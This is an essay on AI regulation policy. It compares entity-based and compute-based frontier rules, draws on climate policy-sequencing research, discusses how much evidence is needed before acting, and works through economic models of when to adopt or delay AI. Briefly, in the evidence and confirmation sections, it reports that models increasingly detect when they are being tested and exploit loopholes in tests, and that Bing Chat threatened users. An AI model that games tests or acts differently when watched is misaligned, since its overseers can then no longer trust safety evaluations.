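### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law's coverage on a characteristic of the company, such as its spending, instead of a compute threshold. They call this entity-based regulation. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

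They argue that training computation is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Models of this type also do better when given more time to reason, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

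The computation count is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and legislators would have to decide whether to include that computation. Training runs often fail partway and restart, so they would also have to decide whether to count the repeated work. A developer might even use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor below the threshold. States could reasonably answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another.

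A law could instead cover any model that proves dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangers, and that the public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

A company's spending is easier to follow, and a law that covers the whole company can deal with security, staff vetting and internal use as well as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. American law therefore regulates drugs mainly as products and banks largely as institutions. They argue that a widely used AI system also needs continuous monitoring, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

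The approach would also simplify reporting. Under a model-based law, someone has to decide when an adjusted model counts as a new one. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and on how it had tested for them. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to make its systems much more capable or add a serious risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the other duties should be. They mention options ranging from simple disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants, and say they may disagree with each other about the details.

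A developer might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Banking and labour law can already treat jointly controlled firms as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, such splitting would be easy to spot. A more serious problem is that the law could miss dangerous models. If cheaper models became able to help people make bioweapons, many of their developers would spend far less than $1 billion, as would anyone who downloaded a published model and removed its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, beyond investing in society's defences and continuing to watch the frontier.

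Their proposal mainly concerns how to regulate frontier models. It does not cover narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and they accept that some use rules may be justified. Their argument is therefore against relying on use rules to control frontier risks, and it gives no reason to delay a law on AI in hiring.

### What frontier rules leave out

Even Toner and Fist, who favoured early steps on frontier models, thought frontier rules would address "only a small fraction" of the policy problems AI creates.

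Advocates of frontier rules can answer, as Whitaker does, that existing law will deal with much of the rest. Perault also relies on existing law, but to justify leaving developers alone. Existing law supports Whitaker's argument better, because legislators wrote the discrimination statutes with employers in mind and had no comparable reason to write rules on training an AI model. But even good discrimination law is little help to applicants who never learn that software ranked their CVs, and a new rule on AI use can require employers to tell them.

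Frontier rules may also favour the companies that are already ahead. If compliance is expensive, it hurts small rivals most. A high spending threshold largely solves that problem by exempting them, but it doesn't prevent regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. Toner and Fist named this as a risk of frontier regulation. With so few firms to regulate, an agency would get most of its information from them and probably recruit from them too. Toner and Fist's own workshops used staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors, and Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. It is hard to find people who understand frontier models and have no connection to the companies that make them.

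### How a first stage could help the second

A government that chooses an order usually hopes that its first law will make the next one easier to pass. Tokson and colleagues expressed a similar hope when they described early AI laws as groundwork for later ones. Climate policy researchers have studied how this might happen and call it policy sequencing.

Many economists consider a price on carbon the cheapest way to cut emissions, but it threatens powerful industries, and the groups that would support it may not exist yet. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) explains that the first climate measures should therefore aim mainly to build groups that will support later ones. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) describes how California and the European Union did this by supporting clean technology before they put a price on carbon. That support made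 the technology cheaper and created businesses that stood to profit from further emissions cuts.

*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a general model. At any moment, several barriers limit how strict a policy can be. An early measure weakens the most restrictive barrier, and the policy can then become stricter until it reaches the next one. The table lists the paper's four barriers, with possible equivalents for frontier rules.

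| Barrier | How an early climate measure weakens it | Possible equivalent for frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Clean technology becomes cheaper | Testing becomes cheaper as developers and auditors gain experience |
| Interest groups | Clean-energy firms grow and support stricter rules | Independent testing firms grow and support stricter rules |
| Institutions | Agencies gain expertise and trust | An office that keeps a register of models learns to assess them |
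| Free riding | Other governments adopt similar rules, so polluters gain less by moving | Other governments adopt similar rules, so developers gain less by moving |

Toner and Fist had the institutional barrier in mind when they called a registry of frontier models a possible "seed crystal" for a more capable regulator. Amodei says Anthropic took a similar approach, first supporting laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests because it expected the disclosures to help legislators design stricter rules later.

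Pahle and colleagues distinguish "ratcheting up", in which a policy becomes stricter, from "ratcheting out", in which it spreads to new sectors, subjects or places. Moving from disclosure to compulsory testing of frontier models would be ratcheting up, while moving from a hiring law to a frontier law would be ratcheting out, which the climate example gives less reason to expect. A solar panel maker gains from a subsidy today and from a carbon price later, but a company that audits hiring tools has little to gain from a law on bioweapons tests. A frontier law would also create few new supporters for a hiring law. A regulator might carry over some general skills, such as recruiting technical staff or reading a model's documentation, but that is a modest benefit.

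### When the first stage gets in the way

Early measures can also make later ones harder. Meckling and colleagues warn that some groups may extract excessive profits from an early policy, and that a country may become locked into it. For instance, a firm that depends on a subsidy may fight to keep it when the government wants to replace it with something better. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020), in *Starting low, reaching high*, add that powerful companies may resist harder when a policy concentrates its costs on them. They discuss remedies including controlling costs, compensating reluctant parties and reviewing the policy regularly so that officials can learn from mistakes.

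Each of these problems could arise with AI. The first law might cost developers enough that they campaign against the second, and the election spending Stan describes shows that some have the money to do so. A clumsy law on AI uses might also discredit rules for frontier development. Anthropic thought that one of the worst things that could happen to efforts to prevent catastrophes was for people to associate necessary rules with "burdensome or illogical" ones.

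A weak first law could also block stronger rules. The federal disclosure standard that Andreessen Horowitz proposes would cover who built a model, when they released it, the period its training data cover, its intended uses, its languages and its terms of service, none of which is a safety test. The firm also wants Congress to take the lead on rules for model development. If Congress adopted that list and preempted the states' frontier laws, developers would have to disclose less than California already requires, and a later Congress would have to start from that weaker standard.

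### How good is the evidence?

Leipprand and colleagues tested the theory on two European policies, the emissions trading scheme and the directive on renewable energy. They traced each policy's history through official documents and earlier research, then interviewed 19 experts. The trading scheme began gently, giving companies almost all their pollution permits for free. The researchers concluded that earlier choices helped both policies become stricter, and that each policy influenced the other. But they had deliberately picked cases where sequencing was likely to appear, their interviewees were disproportionately German, and they acknowledged that they could not fully isolate cause and effect.

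In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found consistent sequences of policies leading towards carbon pricing. This makes it unlikely that California and Europe were odd cases. It doesn't prove that the early policies caused the later ones, since governments may tend to adopt easy measures before hard ones. To establish a cause, as Pahle and colleagues explain, a researcher would have to identify the barrier, show how the early measure weakened it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result.

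All of this research concerns climate. For AI, the closest parallel is the spread of companies' voluntary safety policies, which illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and these policies became a foundation for frontier rules in California, New York and the European Union. That fits the theory well, because a company that already has a safety policy loses little when the law requires one. This ratcheting up happened within frontier regulation, and use rules played no part in it.

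Amodei's later call for compulsory testing fits less well. He had expected transparency to supply the evidence for stricter rules, but his main example of what changed is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software weaknesses alarmed security experts. Leipprand and colleagues would call that an external factor, since the earlier policy did not produce it. Anyone testing sequencing on AI will have to separate the effect of the first laws from that of more capable models, which arrived at about the same time.

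## Should rules wait until a dangerous capability is confirmed?

A government that has chosen an order still has to decide how much evidence to require before it acts. The standard account of this problem, called the evidence dilemma, comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors that makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises because AI models improve from month to month, but researchers need much longer to learn how the models affect society. They worry that acting early may entrench rules that are useless or even harmful.

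The evidence is much better for some risks than for others. The table shows how they judged it on research published before December 2025.

| Risk | Documented | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and sexual deepfakes | People use AI for all of these | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-written text can change beliefs as well as human writing does, and some real cases exist | How widely it will spread |
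| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the flaws in real software | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How much this helps someone who lacks materials, equipment and practical skill |
| Loss of control | Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests | Whether future systems could escape control, which those of 2025 could not |

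A legislature that applied one standard of evidence to every risk would probably start with synthetic media and other present uses, and leave most frontier rules for later. Cyberattacks are an exception, because the danger is documented and grows with the most capable models. Judgements about evidence also go out of date, and a major law can easily take more than a year to pass. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the first edition of the international review, published in January 2025, as listing AI-enabled hacking among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. A year later, Bengio and colleagues named cybersecurity as an area with robust evidence.

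Opponents of use regulation also ask for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who called action on AI discrimination a solution to a problem that "really doesn't exist". The first international review had listed bias among the risks with well-established evidence.

### Unproven risks, unproven remedies and lock-in

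People who want to wait argue that the risk is unproven, that the remedy is unproven, and that early rules will be hard to undo. Evidence that answers one of these claims may not answer the others.

In September 2024, days before California's governor vetoed the frontier bill SB 1047, seventeen academics published a joint statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risk it addresses. They did not define the phrase, but they clearly did not mean every rule. They also thought transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, suggested a registry of capable models, and wanted an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real harm.

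Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, set a stricter condition. He wrote, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks, and that discussion of those risks still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". The condition is sensible in principle, since restricting a chatbot prevents little harm if a search engine gives the same answers.

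Researchers can estimate marginal risk with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with an AI model and another with only the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that early studies of biological weapons found little or no effect. But the studies were small, their participants may have been unrepresentative, and better models soon made the results obsolete. A later study found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially. Even that study used stand-in tasks, because researchers cannot legally or safely have volunteers make a weapon, though they can ask them to grow harmless bacteria. A legislature that waited until it understood marginal risk could wait a long time, and the findings might describe outdated models.

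Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing policy on speculative probabilities. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, they call it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks). An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires because many houses have burned, but nobody has comparable records of such disasters.

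This is a good reason not to treat a forecast of, say, 10 percent as a measurement. But it doesn't mean the true risk is low, and a danger can be predictable without a record of past disasters. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm. Their comparison makes AI forecasts look more reliable than they are, though, because a prediction about a bomb rests on well-tested physics, while AI developers cannot always predict what a new model will do.

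A government may also be sure that a capability is dangerous without knowing which rule would reduce the risk. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk might do more harm than good. They found no solid evidence for the particular compute thresholds that the EU and the Biden administration had chosen. A law that requires models to pass a safety test before release may give false assurance if a model can detect that it is being tested. Restricting models that can find software flaws may hinder attackers who would exploit those flaws, but it can also hinder defenders who would repair them.

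The third claim, about lock-in, is strongest where the technology changes quickly. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argued in July 2025 that legislators keep writing rules for a kind of AI that developers are about to leave behind. The EU drafted its AI Act around particular uses, then added duties for general-purpose models when those became dominant. Reasoning models then made the Act's training threshold a poorer guide, and the EU had to adjust again through a code of practice. Leicht worried that broad rules adopted too soon could "calcify misguided barriers".

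The EU's repeated corrections also show that legislators can revise a bad rule, though doing so has drawbacks. Leicht himself supported transparency rules, which he thought made sense whatever form AI took, and he opposed a moratorium on state laws. He conceded that waiting for visible effects was risky, because a new method could raise capabilities almost overnight, long before the effects showed up in jobs or growth figures.

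Doing nothing can also lock in mistakes, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues show with the early internet. The US Defense Department developed it for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers were already warning about security by 1976, when one article documented 339 computer crimes with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program intended to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and once the internet had become a commercial network it was too late to rebuild its foundations.

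The story is about technical designs, which can be harder to change than laws. It doesn't show that regulators in 1976 would have chosen a better design, and strict security requirements might have limited the openness that made the internet useful. In AI, the closest parallel is probably a developer's decision to publish a powerful model, because nobody can take back the copies.

### Can the available evidence be trusted?

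Casper and colleagues raise a more basic objection to waiting, arguing that the evidence available to policymakers is not a fair sample of the risks.

Demanding too much proof before regulating can weaken rules for both current AI uses and frontier models, because developers disclose selectively and some harms are harder to measure than others. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Researchers can readily spot openly hostile statements about a group of people, but a model trained not to make such statements may still express subtler biases. These are hard to measure in hiring tools as well as in frontier models.

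Casper and colleagues add that a system may work well until it suddenly fails. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster, and engineers disregarded safety warnings partly because of this record. But those warnings were also evidence, so the example better illustrates the danger of ignoring evidence than of waiting for it.

Money may also distort the debate, because many AI researchers work for technology companies or have received funding from them. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people behind the 2024 statement had industry ties that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. A later version mentioned unlisted affiliations without naming them. The news site Transformer observed that many people calling for evidence-based policy were sceptical of catastrophic risk and had criticised SB 1047.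 These interests are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

The best-known precedents are tobacco and fossil fuels. Casper and colleagues present three similar-sounding quotations and ask readers to guess which come from those disputes and which from the debate over SB 1047. According to the California report, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and tobacco companies' internal research confirmed the harm. The companies still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and one executive declared that "Doubt is our product". The first US regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packs, and weak federal rules displaced stronger state efforts.

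Energy companies acted similarly. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

Tobacco and fossil fuel companies obscured good evidence that their products were harmful. It is less clear that frontier developers are hiding anything similar. Several have published worrying test results about their own models, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues expressly avoid attributing the same motives to them. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also famous because the dangers turned out to be real, and a fair comparison would include alarms that came to nothing. Still, the two histories make a strong case for letting outsiders check companies'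 findings, since the public could not otherwise tell honest uncertainty from manufactured doubt.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that the right amount of evidence depends on the kind of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while a process rule limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance about a risk may be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which can supply the missing information.

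They propose 15 goals for governments. Developers would register frontier systems, assess their risks, commission independent assessments and report serious incidents, among other duties. Governments would also protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study AI. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a federal AI safety institute. California's later frontier law, SB 53, also consists mainly of process rules.

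The plan relies partly on the threat of lawsuits. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could show the documents to a jury. A law that required companies to document those dangers would remove the option of staying silent. If courts could also compare developers' precautions, a careless developer would be easier to identify and would have a reason to catch up with its rivals.

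Casper and colleagues argue that process rules usually burden developers far less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take some of the most demanding steps. They also argue that compute thresholds may be too crude for deciding which models to ban but are good enough for deciding who must register, because a mistake there causes only some unnecessary paperwork.

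Another objection is that information collected under light rules will lead to heavy ones. Casper and colleagues accept that this may happen, but only if the information persuades policymakers, and they think a democratic society should not be shielded from facts about the products it uses. This is a convincing defense of collecting the information, but a legislature may still react to one frightening report without weighing the rest.

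A process rule can also restrict conduct in practice. A developer that must obtain an independent assessment before releasing a model has to delay the release if the assessor is slow. If a court penalises a developer for taking fewer precautions than its rivals, the documents describing those precautions start to set a standard of behaviour.

Process rules can also fail to produce useful information. New York City's audit law for hiring tools is mostly a process rule, and weak enforcement left most of the possible problems in the published audits unnoticed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues found that even mandatory incident reporting can suffer from low compliance, as with reports of bad reactions to vaccines. They recommend that officials start with a narrow list of reportable harms, to avoid being overwhelmed by trivial cases, and revise it as they learn.

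### The precautionary principle

Some advocates cite the precautionary principle to support restricting a technology before anyone has confirmed that it is dangerous. Governments adopted a mild form of the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This form permits early action without requiring any particular rule. A stronger form requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they release it.

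Critics object that the strong form also rules out delay, because holding back a model could be dangerous if it would have helped scientists develop a drug or engineers secure a hospital's computers. Bengio and colleagues note that some of the capabilities that could help someone make a biological weapon are also useful in medical research. If a government must avoid every option that might cause serious harm, it can neither allow the model's release nor block it.

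Defenders of precaution can answer that a government can later allow a useful model it has delayed, but it can't undo the release of an engineered pathogen. This argument is persuasive when the possible harm is vast and permanent. But delay can also do permanent harm, because patients who die waiting for a treatment do not benefit when it arrives. Policymakers therefore still have to compare the harm from delaying a model with the harm from allowing it too soon, and economists have tried to make this comparison formally.

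### Where the two sides agreed

The two sides were closer than the argument over SB 1047 suggested. The month he vetoed the bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had signed the 2024 statement calling for strong evidence. Rishi Bommasani, who became one of the study's two lead writers, had also signed it.

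The resulting California report, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. But Bommasani, Singer and colleagues counted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies as evidence, along with harms that had already occurred. They also reported that evidence about weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the veto. In April 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

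They recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting harms. Casper and colleagues had proposed largely the same measures four months earlier. In July, all seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement and three leading contributors to the California report urged governments to encourage testing before release and to make major developers disclose more about their safety practices. They still wanted policy to rest on evidence, but now put more emphasis on using policy to produce that evidence.

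The agreement did not cover every kind of rule. Casper and colleagues had acknowledged that weak evidence might justify postponing substantive rules. Anyone who accepts that has to say what evidence would be strong enough to block a model's release or force its developer to change it.

### What would count as confirmation?

A test can provide evidence before anyone is harmed. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The result confirms that the model had specialised knowledge, but not that a novice could use it to obtain a pathogen, grow it and turn it into a weapon.

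A test score can overstate a model's abilities if the training data included the answers, or understate them if the testers failed to bring them out fully. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outside testers who connected some models to better supporting software found greater hacking ability than tests before release had revealed. A law that treats a test score as confirmation therefore has to specify how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities.

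A real incident is harder to dismiss, but AI's contribution to it may be unclear. If recorded cyberattacks increase, attackers may be using AI, or defenders may be detecting more attacks. Waiting for incidents is reasonable when the early ones are likely to be small enough to learn from. With an engineered pandemic, the first incident could be the catastrophe the rule was supposed to prevent.

Developers have also acted on a lower standard, adding safeguards when they could not rule out a danger. In 2025 OpenAI activated extra safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking, although it lacked definitive evidence that these models could help novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4 because further testing might have shown that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind added safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered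 an early warning for chemical and biological risk. The safeguards included filters on users' questions and the models' answers. Such filters interfere with ordinary use far less than withholding a model does.

This standard works less well for stricter measures. No finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so a law that required such proof before release could block every capable model. The companies were also judging their own products, and a less careful developer might rule out the danger too easily. It makes more sense to demand stronger evidence for more burdensome rules. A government needs little evidence to require registration, and an unresolved danger may justify inexpensive safeguards. But it should have a clear test result or a relevant incident before it blocks a model for long.

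A short delay can be one way to get that result. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about what they could do in cyberattacks. With GPT-5.6, officials wanted access restricted while they found out how dangerous the model was.

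## What do economic models say about acting early or waiting?

When US officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 while they tested it, users temporarily lost some of the model's benefits, but the government gained information. Economists analyse trade-offs like this using option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting has option value only if it brings useful information and at least one of the alternatives is hard to undo.

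### Sunk costs and lasting damage

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this idea to pollution. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a policy if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, but it ignores the possibility of adopting the policy later. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. A rule imposes sunk costs, which favour waiting. For example, a power company can't recover the money it spent on cleaning its smoke if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Environmental damage can also be permanent, so a government that acts early may prevent harm that it could never repair. Pindyck calls this a "sunk benefit", and it favours acting sooner than ordinary analysis would recommend.

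In his basic model, pollution accumulates, the harm from each unit changes unpredictably, and the government chooses when to pay a sunk cost to end emissions. Ordinary analysis, which ignores the uncertainty, gives a level of harm at which the government should act. With uncertainty included, it should wait until harm reaches that level multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as harm becomes less predictable. If the discount rate is 4 percent and harm has no trend but a yearly volatility of 20 percent, γ equals 2, so harm must reach twice the ordinary threshold. At a volatility of 10 percent, it must reach about 1.4 times that threshold.

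Sunk costs dominate in this model partly because each extra unit of pollution does the same damage however much has already accumulated, so there is no tipping point beyond which damage becomes catastrophic. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, argued that not knowing where such a point lies is a reason for earlier and stronger intervention, although he could not say how much earlier or stronger.

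AI rules differ in how much of their cost is sunk. Registering a model costs a developer little, and the developer can stop if the government abolishes the register. If a law makes a company redesign its product or leave the country, the company can't recover that cost when the law is repealed. The damage from AI also differs in how reversible it is, because a firm can stop using a hiring tool but nobody can recall a published model. By Pindyck's reasoning, early action is easiest to justify when the rule is easy to abandon and the step it regulates is hard to reverse.

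Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to preserve governments' options. But a government can preserve options either by postponing a costly rule or by stopping an irreversible release. The better choice depends on how the government expects to learn about AI's harms.

### If time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may cause a disaster that damages every sector using it. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, and some sectors will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will happen. People consider it less likely with each year that passes without one, and they learn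 this at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology.

A sector should switch when the immediate gain is greater than the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. If the sectors differ only in how much damage they would suffer, those whose damage is below a threshold L should adopt:

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − g_O)]

Here α measures how well the new technology suits production, and q is the logarithm of its quality relative to the old one. The current probability that a disaster is coming is μ, and it would arrive at rate λ. The chance that a sector cannot switch back is η. The discount rate is ρ, and the new and old technologies grow at rates g_N and g_O. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and q rises, so the threshold rises and more sectors adopt the new technology.

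In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20 percent. A survey of AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10 percent for existential risk, and they doubled it to allow for lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It would cost each sector using the technology between one and five times the sector's output, and half of those sectors could not switch back. The discount rate is 4 percent and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year.

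Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. The formula allows no adoption for about the first 18 years in the slower case and the first nine in the faster one. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one has fallen from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

The faster-growing technology starts spreading earlier but takes longer to reach every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth can make slower adoption optimal. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and faster growth makes output in the distant future more important, so a short delay matters less. The 60-year figure is sensitive to the second reason because the growth rate of 3.8 percent is close to the discount rate of 4 percent, and optimal adoption falls to zero as the two rates converge.

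The result also depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Even a small chance that the damage would be large justifies a longer delay. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the numbers, so the example is a poor guide to how many years a government should wait.

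In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could be among the first to use AI because it profits from AI-generated disinformation, when it should be among the last because that disinformation would be disastrous for democracy. A tax tailored to each sector could correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage. A single tax on all sectors would delay adoption without changing the order.

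Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a temporary ban, under which sectors with damage above a cutoff must wait until a set date to adopt the technology, while other sectors may adopt it freely. They call this a "regulatory sandbox", although the term usually means a supervised trial. If firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, some version of this policy is better than no regulation.

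This is a form of use regulation, and Acemoglu and Lensman compare it to the EU's list of high-risk uses. Their argument supports rules on frontier development much less directly, because the technology in their model improves at the same rate whatever the government does. The government can control only where people use it.

### If use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected to the assumption that people can discover a technology's harms without using it. He called this "lab learning" and contrasted it with learning by doing. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess before release. Researchers can measure how a chatbot affects one student's essay in a laboratory, but they can't easily test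 how schools will change their exams in response, or what students will then learn.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a model with two periods. In each period, full adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The government initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. It chooses a level of adoption x, between zero and one, for the first period. If AI is harmful, the government finds out with probability x, so wider use makes discovery more likely. A discount factor δ reduces the value of second-period benefits and damage.

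If adoption is reversible, the government can adopt fully, learn whether AI is harmful, and continue only if it is safe. The expected value is:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing, which the government receives only if AI is safe. Adoption is worthwhile when the sum is positive, which means μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The January 2024 manuscript gives the denominator as d − δb, but that does not follow from its payoff formula.) Without learning, μ would have to be below b/d, which is a lower threshold. It may therefore be worthwhile for a government to adopt AI that it expects to do more harm than good at first, because it can stop if the harm appears.

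If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic government, which would adopt AI even if it couldn't learn from doing so, may start smaller because it can't withdraw later. A pessimistic government, which would otherwise reject AI, may adopt a little to learn whether more would be safe. Gans (2025), the published version of the paper, keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

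### A worked example

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, the discount factor is 0.9 and the probability of harm is 0.35. The expected damage in one period is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, which exceeds the benefit by 0.4, so a government that could learn nothing should not adopt.

If adoption is reversible and full use reveals any harm, the government still expects to lose 0.4 in the first period. But there is a 65 percent chance that AI is safe, in which case the government gains a further 1 in the second period. After discounting, that chance is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, which brings the total to 0.185, so the government should adopt at once. The corrected formula gives the same result, because under it the government should adopt whenever the probability of harm is below about 0.39. The formula as printed would raise that limit to about 0.61, so the government would adopt at a probability of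 0.5 even though the expected value is −0.55.

If adoption is irreversible, the government learns about harm but can't withdraw what it has already adopted. With these numbers, even a small amount of adoption has a negative expected value, so the best choice is not to adopt at all. If the probability of harm were slightly lower, at 0.27, adopting at about 45 percent of full scale would be worth roughly 0.07, because the government could expand adoption if no harm appeared.

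Now suppose a laboratory test can catch half of harmful cases before anyone uses the technology. The government waits one period for the test and adopts the technology only if it passes. AI has a 65 percent chance of being safe, which brings a benefit of 1, and a 17.5 percent chance of being harmful but passing the test, which brings a net loss of 3. The expected result is 0.65 − 0.525 = 0.125, or 0.1125 after discounting.

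| How harm comes to light | Best choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Through use, and adoption is reversible | Adopt fully now and stop if harm appears | 0.185 |
| Through use, and adoption is irreversible | Do not adopt | 0 |
| Through a test that catches half of harmful cases | Wait one period and adopt after a clean test | 0.1125 |

The best choice depends on how many harmful cases the test catches. If it caught fewer than about 38 percent, a clean result would not justify adoption. If it caught more than about 58 percent, waiting for the test would be better even than reversible adoption. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a policy based on a similar choice. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a trial, and uses the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the system. They argue that taxes on harm would not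 work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes.

Governments can also reduce the damage directly, for example by improving cybersecurity or helping people who lose their jobs. Gans points out that this makes learning by doing less harmful but also less valuable, because there is less harm to avoid. If adoption is reversible, spending on protection therefore weakens the case for adopting quickly to learn.

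### An adaptive speed limit

Frontier developers learn from both tests and use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines these two ways of learning in one model. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, which can mean developing it further or deploying it more widely. Both scaling up and waiting reveal information. The firm can hold the technology at its present level but cannot reduce it.

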